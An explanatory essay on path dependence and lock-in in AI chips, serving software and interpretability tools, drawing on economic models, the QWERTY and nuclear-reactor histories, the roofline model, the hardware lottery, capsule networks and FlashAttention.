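# Path dependence and lock-in in AI hardware, software and safety tools

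## The layers of an AI system, and what lock-in means

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events and choices, and not only on the merits of the options. Path dependence can lead to lock-in, where users stay with an established option because switching would take more money or effort than they are willing to spend, even if they would choose another option when starting afresh. Economists developed both ideas by studying cases such as typewriter keyboards and railway gauges. AI systems are a natural place to look for more cases, because engineers build them in layers and each layer has to fit the ones next to it. A group that trains a model today inherits a kind of chip, the low-level code for that chip, a programming library and a set of tools for inspecting and testing the model. Other people made most of those choices, often years ago and for reasons unrelated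 to safety.

### One request, from text to chip

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, with a recipe for combining them with the input. A separate program, the serving engine, runs the trained model for many users at once. vLLM is an open-source serving engine, and Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a user's request through the August 2025 version.

The request first reaches a server process that handles web traffic. This process splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words, each with its own number) and sends them to the engine core, where the request joins a queue. At each step of a loop, the engine selects some requests, runs the model once on all of them together, usually adds one token to each answer, and checks whether any answer is complete. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 steps, unless the engine uses a method that guesses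 several tokens ahead.

In the first turn, the engine processes all the tokens in the user's question together, which usually keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. Each later turn processes only the newest token, but the chip must load all the weights from memory again, so memory speed limits how fast the engine produces tokens. The two stages therefore put different demands on the hardware.

The engine runs the model using a framework, the library in which researchers write and train models. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, the model inside the engine is an ordinary module of PyTorch, a widely used framework. Each worker process controls one accelerator, a chip built for neural network arithmetic, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU). A typical machine with four GPUs runs six processes: the server, the engine core and four workers.

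PyTorch represents the model as a series of operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Each operation needs a kernel, a small program that performs it on one kind of accelerator. Programmers write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs using CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Frameworks include many kernels, but engineers write special ones where speed matters most, and vLLM's developers warn that writing them for every model takes a lot of time and a deep understanding of the hardware.

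Kernels are probably the software most tightly bound to the chip. AMD, which makes competing GPUs, has its own serving engine. According to AMD's *ATOM architecture guide*, the engine carries over vLLM's way of grouping requests, but its attention kernels and several others come from AMD's own library.

### Inside the model, and where the tools attach

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. These layers are stages inside the model, separate from the layers of chips and software around it. Each one begins with attention, a step that brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each a short list of numbers. It compares each token's query with that token's own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the results into weights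 that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. A small network then processes each token's list separately.

Attention takes more computation as a text gets longer. Each time a layer applies it, a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and one of 2,000 tokens needs about two million. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the engine keeps them in memory. vLLM sets memory aside in blocks of 16 tokens, so a question of 17 tokens takes up two blocks.

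A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a request. They are new for each request, whereas the weights stay the same, and people study them to learn how the model reached an answer. Within one run of the model, information moves in only one direction through a fixed number of layers. To work on a problem for longer, an ordinary transformer has to write tokens and read them back in. When those tokens contain intermediate reasoning before the answer, researchers call the text a chain of thought. People can read it without special tools, but it is not guaranteed to be a faithful record of the computation.

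Researchers use interpretability tools to study a model's activations, and these tools usually connect to the model through the framework. In PyTorch, a programmer can attach a hook to any part of a model. A hook is a function that runs whenever that part runs and can copy or change its activations. A researcher might pass the copies to a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a few active features that people can try to interpret.

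Optimizations that speed up serving engines also make it harder for tools to read a model's internal values. By default, vLLM records the GPU's work in advance and replays the recording, as Gordic explains, and Python hooks do not run during a replay. Operators can turn the recordings off, but the engine then runs more slowly. Fast attention kernels cause a related problem because many of them never write the full table of attention weights to memory, so a tool cannot copy it.

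An evaluation harness is software that gives a model test tasks and tools and scores its answers. It attaches at the very top of the system. In the simplest case, it only sends text to the server and reads the reply. It doesn't need the model's activations, so moving it to another chip should take little work, but it is tied to the format of the tasks and requests.

### What holds a choice in place

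The least interesting reason old choices persist is that equipment lasts. Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes how owners keep using inferior machines they have already paid for, because running them costs less than buying and running replacements. The purchase price is a sunk cost, meaning money that can't be recovered and that should not by itself affect the next decision. Suppose, with invented prices, that an operator's three-year-old accelerators produce a million tokens for $2 in power and upkeep, while new chips would do it for $1 plus $1.50 towards their purchase. The operator is right to keep the old chips because $2 is less than $2.50, regardless of what the old chips cost. This kind of persistence ends when the chips wear out.

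Switching costs can last longer. A switching cost is the money, time and performance a user loses by moving from one option to another. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces it to any investment specific to the current seller that the buyer would have to repeat for a new one. Kernels tuned to one maker's chips are such an investment.

vLLM's documentation happens to contain an example small enough to see whole. At version 0.6.4 the developers changed the way the engine sets up a model. They updated every model inside the project themselves, while people who maintained models outside it had to add adapter code, a dozen or so lines in the sample that vLLM prints. Moving a large body of kernels to another chip is the same kind of cost on a very different scale.

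Network effects make an option more valuable to each user as more people use it or build products for it. Klemperer distinguishes direct from indirect network effects. In a direct effect, users benefit from one another, as when a researcher who writes in PyTorch can run the code of everyone else who does. An indirect effect works through a related product. For example, the vLLM engine supports more than 50 types of open model. The developer of a new model has a reason to make it run on an engine with many users, and supporting more models brings the engine more users.

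The installed base is the stock of a technology already in use, such as the accelerators now in data centres. A programmer with time to write a kernel for only one chip will tend to pick the chip most people own. Klemperer points out that an installed base also raises expectations of future sales. Buyers who expect a chip to have good software in five years have a reason to buy it now.

Farrell and Klemperer argue in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that switching costs and network effects can lock in single customers or entire markets if the products are incompatible. AI products don't always meet that condition. vLLM's server accepts requests in the format OpenAI uses for its own models, so an application written for one can often move to the other with few code changes, however many users either has.

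Replacing a system's layers at different times adds a further difficulty, as railways show. Puffert notes that no track or rolling stock from the early nineteenth century is still in service, yet over half of the world's railway routes use the gauge that George Stephenson adopted from a coal tramway near Newcastle. Track and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit what is still in use. A data centre that replaces its chips in one year and its serving software in another is in much the same position, because nobody ever chooses the whole system afresh. Lock-in could therefore outlast any one generation of chips, although software is much easier to rewrite than track is to relay.

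### Three degrees of path dependence

None of this shows that users would be better off with something else. For example, AMD's guide describes how an engine for AMD's chips records the GPU's work into "CUDA graphs", which is Nvidia's name for the technique. AMD presumably uses the name for historical reasons, since programmers had already learned Nvidia's vocabulary, and nobody is worse off as a result.

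Paul David, the economic historian who made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of path dependence, insisted on this distinction. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (David, 2000) defines lock-in as a system's entry into a stable state that it cannot leave without a shock from outside. That state may be the best available, as good as any other, or one that everybody would have wished to avoid. David (2005) used a separate term, "QWERTY-effects", for cases in which decentralised markets settle on an inefficient outcome. So if people chose a framework because others had, its popularity is evidence that history matters. To show that they are trapped, one also has to identify a better option and estimate the cost of switching to it.

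*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) had already proposed a stricter classification, with three degrees of path dependence. For example, interpretability researchers might settle on one file format for storing activations. If a rival format would have served equally well, the path dependence is first-degree and harmless. It is second-degree if the format was a sensible choice at the time but handles later, larger models badly. Researchers then regret the choice, but only in hindsight can they see that it was a mistake. The third degree is the only one that is a failure someone could have corrected. It requires that researchers knew of a better format and did not adopt it, even though adopting it, at the start or later, would have been worth the effort and expense.

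In judging whether an outcome "could" be improved, Liebowitz and Margolis count every cost of the remedy, including the cost of getting all the users to agree. If agreement would cost more than the better format is worth, they consider keeping the existing format the right decision, not a market failure.

They think third-degree cases are rare, because people who know of a worthwhile improvement will pay to bring it about. The owner of a better technology can sell it below cost until it catches on and recover the money later. Their test case was the contest between the Betamax and VHS video formats, which is often told as a story of the worse product winning. Sony's Betamax had about a two-year lead in the United States, but VHS machines arrived there in 1977 with four hours of recording time to Betamax's two, and by mid-1979 they were outselling Betamax by more than two to one. There is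 also little evidence that Betamax had the better picture. Of four reviews in a consumer magazine, two favoured VHS, one favoured Betamax and one found no difference. Network effects did not preserve Betamax's lead, but they did play some part, since Puffert cites evidence that manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so.

David objects that the third degree is close to empty by definition, because rational people will already have made any move that everyone knows would leave them better off after all costs. He also thinks this way of counting costs leaves out a loss, since a better early choice might have avoided the cost of switching altogether. That seems right, and it means a second-degree case can do serious harm even though nobody knowingly made a bad choice.

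British coal wagons are the hardest case for the sceptics. Small, antiquated wagons stayed on the railways until after the Second World War. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Scott that modern wagons and matching track facilities would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent and earned a social return of about 24 percent. But collieries and other private owners held many of the wagons, regulation obliged the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and the savings would have been small until most of the old wagons had been replaced. The old wagons disappeared after the state nationalised both the railways and the mines. Even this case may not count as third-degree path dependence, because Scott did not consider what changing the ownership and rules would have cost.

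The argument that markets correct such errors is strongest when the people who choose also get the gain, as buyers of video recorders did. AI safety looks more like the case of the wagons. A company that picks a slower serving engine because researchers can inspect it bears the whole loss of speed, while part of the benefit goes to the public. The pressure to correct a bad choice is therefore probably weaker in AI safety, though this is an argument from incentives and not yet evidence about any particular chip or tool.

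### Four safety properties

A choice of chip or tool can affect safety through four properties of an AI system. The first is whether people can inspect the model. A laboratory whose chips run only an unfamiliar framework may have to rebuild its interpretability tools before it can examine the model's activations. The second is the security of the software and hardware, which depends on how much everyone shares, because a flaw in a common library exposes all its users and a single repair can protect them. The third is whether an outsider can verify a computation, which depends partly on the chip. Different chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so an honest repeat on other hardware may not match exactly. The fourth is whether engineers can add safeguards later. Some safeguards need physical parts, such as a protected store for secret keys, which a software update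 cannot add to a chip made without one.

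## Why early choices become hard to reverse

People could reverse most early choices, which aren't physically fixed the way a chip's missing parts are, but they don't because of what other people have chosen in the meantime. The economist W. Brian Arthur built a small model of this in which every adopter acts sensibly and the group can still end up with the worse option. He circulated an early version as *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) and published the best-known version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

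### Arthur's model

Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters choose one at a time, each when an old machine wears out, so nobody can wait. Each adopter is equally likely to prefer A or B. Adopters value their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
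| Adopter who prefers A | 10 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of A | 8 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of B |
| Adopter who prefers B | 8 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of A | 10 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of B |

If seven people have chosen A and three have chosen B, an adopter who prefers B gets 8 + 3.5 = 11.5 from A and 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 from B. If one more person had chosen A, A would be worth 12 and this adopter would choose it. In general, people who prefer B switch to A only when A leads by more than 4 adopters, because the benefit of A's larger user base then exceeds their 2-point preference for B. After that, every later adopter chooses A, which increases its lead further.

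Until one side gets that far ahead, everyone takes their favourite, so A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each adopter. The lead is a random walk that starts at 0 and stops at 5 or −5, assuming that an adopter who faces a tie keeps their favourite. If T(x) is the average number of further adopters needed for lock-in when the lead is x, then T(x) equals 1 plus the average of T(x + 1) and T(x − 1), and T is zero at 5 and −5. The formula T(x) = 25 − x² meets both conditions, because the average of (x + 1)² and (x − 1)² is x² + 1. The market therefore locks in after T(0) = 25 adopters on average. If a coin toss settles ties, as in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the average falls to about 20.

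In the same walk, A's chance of winning when it leads by x is (x + 5)/10. The first adopter's choice of A raises that chance from 50 to 60 percent, even if they came first only because a machine broke down a week early. A lead of three raises it to 80 percent.

With these numbers neither technology is better overall, so nothing is lost whichever wins. If the people who prefer A instead value it at 11, a market where everyone uses A is worth half a point more per person than one where everyone uses B. B must also lead by more than 6 before people who prefer A switch to it. Yet A wins only 7 times in 12. In the other 5, the market settles on the worse option even though nobody chose badly.

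Reversing a lead takes a larger subsidy as the lead grows. In the original example, a subsidy of a little over 0.5 would bring B's supporters back when A leads by 5, but at a lead of 25 it would take more than 10.5. Arthur concludes that small taxes and subsidies cannot shift a market that has locked in, and that a subsidy large enough to revive the loser may drive out the winner instead.

All of this depends on increasing returns, where a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. If adoption doesn't change a technology's value, everyone keeps to their favourite and the market splits about evenly. If adoption makes a technology worse, as when hydroelectric power runs out of good dam sites, adopters drift towards whichever technology is behind. Arthur also allows for benefits that level off. If only the first three adopters of each technology add to its value, adoption can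 add at most 1.5 points, which never outweighs a 2-point preference, so A and B coexist permanently. Many real technologies probably stop improving with use at some point, so a market leader with increasing returns won't necessarily take the whole market.

In Arthur's second case, everyone has the same tastes. Each adopter initially gets a payoff of 10 from A or 4 from B, but A's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who adopt it, and B's by 3. The first person chooses A. The eleventh also chooses A, which now offers 11, while B still offers 4. B would have been the better choice for a large market, but no single adopter has a reason to start with it. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that B overtakes A after 30 adoptions if all users share in later improvements. If early users are stuck with the version they bought, B's total payoff is higher only after 50.

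They also doubt that real buyers would behave this way. An adopter who knew the payoffs would let others go first, and Arthur rules this out only by assuming that adopters' old machines force them to decide. If users do share in later improvements and everybody expects a large market, they can all pick B, and none of them would then want to change. That is right, but they could also all settle on A, because someone who expects a hundred others to choose A would get only 4 by choosing B alone. People can know which option is best without knowing which one the others will choose, so someone still has to coordinate their choices.

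### Where the extra value comes from

Arthur's 0.5 combines several effects. One is learning, since engineers fix the faults that users find. Another is the network effect, which Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). The indirect kind, in which a computer with more owners attracts more software, can shut a smaller rival out entirely, because software costs a lot to write and little to copy. Suppose that adapting a program to a new computer costs $100,000, and that one owner in ten will buy it at a profit of $10. The developer breaks even at 100,000 owners. A rival computer with only 50,000 owners doesn't get the program, and so is less attractive to new buyers.

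Because the software arrives after the purchase, buyers have to guess which machine will be popular. In Katz and Shapiro's analysis, a machine can become popular because buyers expect it to. They also found that firms with large networks tend to resist making their products compatible with others, even where compatibility would benefit society as a whole, because rivals would then share the advantage of the large network.

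Switching costs affect customers who have already chosen a product. If moving to an equally good rival would cost a customer $2 million, the current seller can charge almost $2 million more than the rival before the customer leaves. Farrell and Klemperer describe how sellers then offer bargains to new customers and charge high prices to those who can no longer leave easily. Sellers still compete, but much of that competition happens before the first sale.

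### When to switch, and why past spending doesn't count

A user should switch when the expected future gains are worth more than the cost of switching. Later gains count for less because money in hand can earn interest. With a yearly gain g and an interest rate r, switching is worthwhile if g/(1 + r) + g/(1 + r)² + …, with one term for each year the gain lasts, exceeds the switching cost.

In an invented example, a company has spent $5 million on software for its current chips. Switching to another chip would cost $2 million and save $600,000 a year for four years. The savings add up to $2.4 million, but at 10 percent interest they are worth only $1.9 million today, so the company should keep its current chips. If the savings lasted a fifth year, they would be worth about $2.3 million today, and the company should switch.

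The $5 million is not part of that calculation. If the company stays, it has spent $5 million plus the cost of running the old chips. If it moves, it has spent the same $5 million, plus $2 million, plus the running cost less the savings. The $5 million is in both totals, so it does not affect the difference between them, whatever its size. The working software that the money bought does matter, because it is useful in the future, and the cost of replacing it is already counted in the $2 million.

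Network effects complicate the rule because one user's gain depends on what the others do. Suppose ten laboratories share a data format. If all of them moved to a better format, each would gain 3 and lose 1 in switching. A laboratory that moved alone would be worse off by 4 because it could no longer share data with the other nine. Each laboratory that correctly applies the rule on its own therefore stays put, and each forgoes a net gain of 2. To move together, they need an agreement or a member large enough for the rest to follow.

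The sunk-cost fallacy is the reasoning error of carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested for it in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). In their field experiment, 60 people buying season tickets at a university theatre were randomly assigned to pay the full price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. All had been willing to pay the full price, so the groups should have been about equally keen on the plays. Over the first half of the season, the full-price group used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. In the second half, the difference was no longer statistically reliable.

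They found a much larger effect with a hypothetical scenario. Students imagined running a company that had put $10 million into an aircraft invisible to radar. When the project was 90 percent complete, a competitor started selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last tenth of the budget to finish. A separate group faced the same competitor but had no project already under way, and only 10 of 60 would have spent $1 million on such an aircraft. Part of that gap may come from the words "90 percent complete", since a nearly finished project can look like a safer investment. The theatre experiment doesn't have this weakness, though its effect was modest and faded within months.

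Lock-in is hard to judge because the sunk-cost fallacy and a real switching cost look alike from outside. A team that keeps its old tools may be giving weight to money it can't recover, or it may have done the sum above correctly. Someone can talk a team out of the fallacy, but a switching cost remains until somebody pays it or lowers it.

### The QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine's metal typebars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, and he spent years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the clashes. Remington's mechanics more or less completed the layout in 1873. QWERTY machines were still uncommon at the start of the 1880s, when David estimates there were little more than 5,000 in the United States. Other makers soon had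 designs without typebars, which could not jam in this way. Some used a keyboard called the Ideal, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

David puts the turning point in the late 1880s, when touch typing appeared and its teachers built it around Remington's layout. From then on, a typewriter was worth more to an office if trained typists could use it, and typists did best to learn the layout most offices had. This was an indirect network effect, with typing skills in place of software. Employers had little reason to pay for training in another layout, because typists could take the skill to another employer. Building a machine with any keyboard had become cheap and retraining a typist expensive, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, even the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY.

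The history explains why one layout won, but David needed a better keyboard to show that the wrong one had won. He pointed to the layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout would pay for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work. If so, almost every office in the world was passing up a large saving.

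Liebowitz and Margolis challenged this claim in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and set out the evidence for general readers in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). They eventually found a copy of the Navy report. In the experiment, 14 typists practised on Dvorak machines for 83 hours and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a rise of 75 percent. A comparison group of 18 took further training on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent from 29 words a minute.

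The report measured the two groups' improvement differently. For the Dvorak group, it compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which counted some early progress as part of the starting level. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured improvement by almost half. Without it, the QWERTY group's gain would be roughly 50 percent. That is still below the Dvorak group's 75 percent, but the report does not explain how either group was chosen and omits the QWERTY typists' scores for intelligence and dexterity. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and was the Navy's leading expert on such studies. Earle Strong, a professor who worked on office-machine standards, reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

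Strong later ran his own test for the US government. His typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, just to regain their old QWERTY speed, and he advised against retraining.

The sceptics have the stronger case, at least about the size of the loss. Dvorak's layout may be somewhat faster, but nobody has shown that it is fast enough to make relearning worthwhile for an experienced typist. David noted that the Apple IIc came with a switch that changed the layout instantly, and he doubted that many people would use it. For someone with a personal computer, such a switch removes most of the network effect and leaves only the time it takes to relearn. People who still don't change presumably expect to gain little, although many have never looked into it.

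David's explanation of how the layout spread still holds, but his claim that the industry standardised on the wrong system has much less support. The distinction has had practical consequences because lock-in arguments later featured in antitrust cases, most famously the one against Microsoft, as Liebowitz and Margolis recount in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (2013).

### Light-water reactors

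An early choice may have committed the nuclear industry to a more dangerous design. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and also slows the neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, writes that light water was considered inferior to other technologies, and traces its dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. By the time a civilian market appeared, light water had a long head start, and it was entrenched before its rivals were ready.

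A reactor design that suits a submarine may not suit a power station. A submarine needs a small reactor that produces a lot of power for its size. Its core heats up quickly if cooling fails, and it needs cooling even after the operators stop the chain reaction, because its radioactive products keep releasing heat. In 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima cut the power to the cooling systems, and three light-water reactors melted down. Designs with a large mass of graphite in the core heat up more slowly, which gives operators more time.

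Some writers go further than Cowan's economic argument. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) argues that commitment to light water reactors blocked alternatives that were both safer and cheaper. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* similarly claims that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents.

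The historical record only partly fits Cowan's account. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, and Britain's Calder Hall was supplying electricity in 1956, a year before the first large American station. The historians Bupp and Derian, quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, say that Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make the gas-graphite design the world's standard but sold their last such plant in 1967, and that Canada's heavy-water design survived as the one potential competitor. Light water therefore won even though other countries had funded alternatives. A defender of Cowan can answer that naval funding had given light water more experience than any civilian programme could match, and Nuclear Engineering International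 also holds that factors outside the technology largely drove the choice.

It is also hard to establish which reactor design is safer, because each fails differently. In a light-water reactor, losing the water also stops the chain reaction. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl used graphite to slow its neutrons and water to cool it, and losing water sped up the reaction. Sodium, which cools another family of reactors, burns in air. An industry committed to one type of reactor can still improve on the safety of its first models. Westinghouse's AP1000, a later light-water reactor, is designed to cool itself for three days without pumps or outside power.

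Nobody can observe a gas-cooled reactor that has had as many years of refinement as light water. Cowan built this difficulty into a later model, which Liebowitz and Margolis describe. In it, each trial of a technology improves it and also reveals how good it is, so buyers who stop trying the alternatives no longer learn about them. The naval head start very probably explains much of light water's success. Whether it left the world with a more dangerous set of reactors is still an open question, because answering it would require a comparison with reactors that nobody built.

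### Collingridge's dilemma

The US Navy chose light-water reactors around 1950, when hardly anyone had experience of reactor accidents. By 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the United States had dozens of light-water plants. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

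Arthur's model gives a numerical example of the same dilemma. At the start, a single adopter shifts the odds by ten percentage points, so a regulator could steer the market with very little intervention. But in his second case, the early payoffs favour A, the wrong technology, and a regulator who relied on them would back it.

Collingridge advised decision-makers to expect mistakes and prefer options they could correct quickly and cheaply, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. Following this advice can mean paying to maintain a second option, and Arthur likewise suggests that a central authority could fund promising technologies that few people use. But a backup takes money and engineers away from the leading technology, and most of the time it will turn out to have been unnecessary. The dilemma is also weaker in some cases than in others. Governments got rid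 of leaded petrol despite the refineries, engines and decades of habit that supported it, partly because new fuel could flow through the old pumps.

### What would show that a lock-in does harm

Anyone who claims that lock-in is harmful has to name a better alternative that people have built or could build with current knowledge, because any working technology looks flawed compared with an idealized design. The case need not be what Liebowitz and Margolis call third-degree path dependence, in which people could have avoided the worse outcome with what they knew at the time, because a safety regulator will care about the harm whether or not anyone was at fault.

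The next step is to compare the options, which the Navy study did badly. Both options need the same tests and similar users, and the person running the comparison should not own a patent on either. If one option has had far more development, a fair comparison also requires an estimate of how much the other would improve with the same effort. That estimate may only be a range. If the range includes the possibility that the less developed option would be no better at all, as it seems to for gas-cooled reactors, nobody knows which option is better.

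The gain, including any harm that outsiders avoid, then has to exceed the whole cost of moving.

Finally, there should be evidence that switching costs or network effects keep people where they are. Newcomers provide the best test because they have no old skills or equipment to protect. If they choose the established option even where compatibility hardly matters, they probably just prefer it. If they choose something else while existing users stay, switching costs are the likelier explanation. If everyone says they would move as soon as the others did, the obstacle is co-ordination, which a standards body or one large buyer might be able to overcome.

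## How chips favour some model designs over others

Anyone who compares two model designs has to run both on some chip, and most chips suit one design better than the other. The H100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, multiplies large tables of numbers at close to a thousand trillion operations a second but adds them together at only about half a trillion. Designers therefore look for models that consist mostly of large multiplications.

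### Matrix units and the roofline formula

Accelerators get most of their speed from matrix units, circuits that multiply two small tables of numbers (matrices). To multiply two 16 × 16 matrices, a chip fetches 512 numbers and performs 4,096 multiplications, so it uses each number 16 times. This reuse saves time because fetching a number from main memory usually takes much longer than multiplying it.

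The H100 has 80 GB of main memory beside the processor, which can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from it. The chip itself has a few tens of megabytes of memory that is roughly ten times faster. A good kernel brings each piece of data onto the chip once, does as much work as possible on it there, and writes back only the result.

In 2009 Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published the roofline model, a formula for the highest speed a program can reach:

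attainable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. An H100 can do up to about 989 trillion operations a second when multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers, and it can move up to 3.35 trillion bytes a second to or from memory. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 295, so a program that does fewer than 295 operations per byte spends some of its time waiting for memory.

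| Task on an H100 | Operations per byte | Speed limit (trillion operations a second) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 4096 × 4096 matrices | 1,365 | 989 | 100% |
| Generate a token for each of 64 users (weights only) | 64 | 214 | 22% |
| Generate a token for one user (weights only) | 1 | 3.35 | 0.3% |
| Add two arrays | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.06% |

The matrix product in the first row takes 2 × 4096³ operations, or about 137 billion. Reading two matrices and writing a third, at two bytes a number, moves about 101 million bytes. Adding the same two matrices moves as many bytes but needs only 17 million operations. The addition takes at least 30 microseconds and the product at least 140, although the product involves more than 8,000 times as much arithmetic.

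The middle rows show why serving engines run many requests together. For a single user, the chip fetches each two-byte weight to do one multiplication and one addition. With 64 users, it does 64 times as much arithmetic per fetch.

The formula gives only an upper limit, and the peak of 989 trillion operations a second applies only to work that the matrix units can do. The H100's ordinary arithmetic units reach about 67 trillion on 32-bit numbers. A design that cannot use the matrix units therefore has a peak speed about one-fifteenth as high, even if memory doesn't slow it down.

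### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. She dates backpropagation, the standard method for training them, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 researchers had combined it with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image. Yet by her count, deep neural networks took about three more decades to win wide acceptance.

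Hooker attributes much of the delay to hardware. General-purpose processors passed data through a single channel to memory, so training a network with many layers quickly used up their memory bandwidth. Companies built special machines for AI in the 1980s, but designed most of them for programs that manipulate logical statements. A few groups made neural network chips in the 1990s but could not afford to keep improving them without a consumer market to fund the work. GPUs, which were built to draw graphics, had such a market in video games, and in the 2000s researchers discovered that they were also good at multiplying matrices.

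That history makes it very likely that hardware held neural networks back, but it doesn't show by how many years. Researchers in 1990 also lacked the millions of labelled photographs that the internet later supplied, and several techniques that made deep networks easier to train. Hooker concedes that it is "hard to model the counterfactual", meaning how an idea would have done on different hardware. The episode was a long delay rather than a permanent lock-in, but it took a boom in video games to end it.

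Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, engineers at Google DeepMind, set out the opposing view on the blog Computer Architecture Today: deep learning won on merit, because it improved most with added computation. This view draws on Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the claim that the methods that win in AI are those that improve most as computation increases.

Which method improves most depends on which kind of computation gets cheaper. If matrix products become ten times cheaper while the cost of irregular memory access hardly changes, methods built on matrix products will improve faster, whatever their other merits. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe the resulting loop, in which chips favour certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies then build chips even more specialised for them. This is an indirect network effect of the kind Katz and Shapiro analysed, with algorithms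 in place of software.

### Capsule networks

Hooker's main recent example is the capsule network, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google proposed in 2017. An ordinary image network records how strongly a feature such as a nose is present. A capsule also records the feature's pose, which includes its position, angle and size. The network multiplies each part's pose by a learned matrix to predict the pose of the whole face, and strengthens the connections between parts whose predictions agree. A convolution with matrix capsules multiplies many tiny matrices, rather than single numbers as in an ordinary convolution, and has to rearrange data between steps.

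Paul Barham and Michael Isard, also at Google, found that this ran reasonably well on ordinary processors and badly on accelerators. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), they argue that it ran badly because accelerators are hard to program well, so engineers tune a small set of large kernels by hand, and frameworks then offer researchers little beyond those kernels.

A researcher with a new operation could use a tool that searches automatically for a fast kernel, or assemble the operation from kernels that the framework already had. Barham and Isard tried the first option on an ordinary convolution, and after an hour of searching, the result was still eight times slower than it should have been. In another test, a tool called Tensor Comprehensions took about 17 minutes to beat hand-tuned CUDA code, but a full program needs many kernels. Assembling the capsule operation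 from existing kernels was the easiest and fastest method, even though it copied and rearranged about a hundred times as much data as necessary. In roofline terms, this cuts the operations per byte by a factor of about a hundred.

On the evidence so far, capsule networks were probably not a better design that was lost. *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (Nair and Jiang, 2018), a student project at Princeton, made training 2.2 times faster with custom kernels. Rahoof, Chaturvedi and Shafique were still designing dedicated hardware for capsules in *FastCaps* (2025). Researchers could therefore get round the speed problem with extra work, and a dramatic gain in accuracy would presumably have persuaded more of them to do so. But the original capsule network misclassified about 10.6 percent of images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, when the best convolutional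 networks were below 4 percent.

But slow experiments also mean fewer improvements, so the hardware may partly explain the gap in accuracy. Capsules are good evidence that chips make some ideas harder to explore, but weak evidence that they held back a better design.

### FlashAttention

A transformer's attention step was not a perfect fit for GPUs either. The usual method writes a table of scores to main memory, with one entry for every pair of tokens. It reads the table back to turn the scores into weights (softmax), writes the weights out, and reads them again to average the values. Each entry is therefore moved four times at two bytes each, for a total of eight bytes. If each query and key has 128 numbers, each entry takes 512 arithmetic operations. That is 64 operations per byte, which limits an H100 to about 22 percent of its peak speed.

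Tri Dao and colleagues removed most of this traffic in 2022 with FlashAttention. Their kernel takes a small block of queries and works through the keys and values block by block in the chip's fast memory. Softmax divides each weight by a total that isn't known until the last block, so the kernel keeps a running total and the largest score so far. When it finds a larger score, it scales down its earlier partial results to match. The full table never reaches main memory, and the answer is the same apart from rounding.

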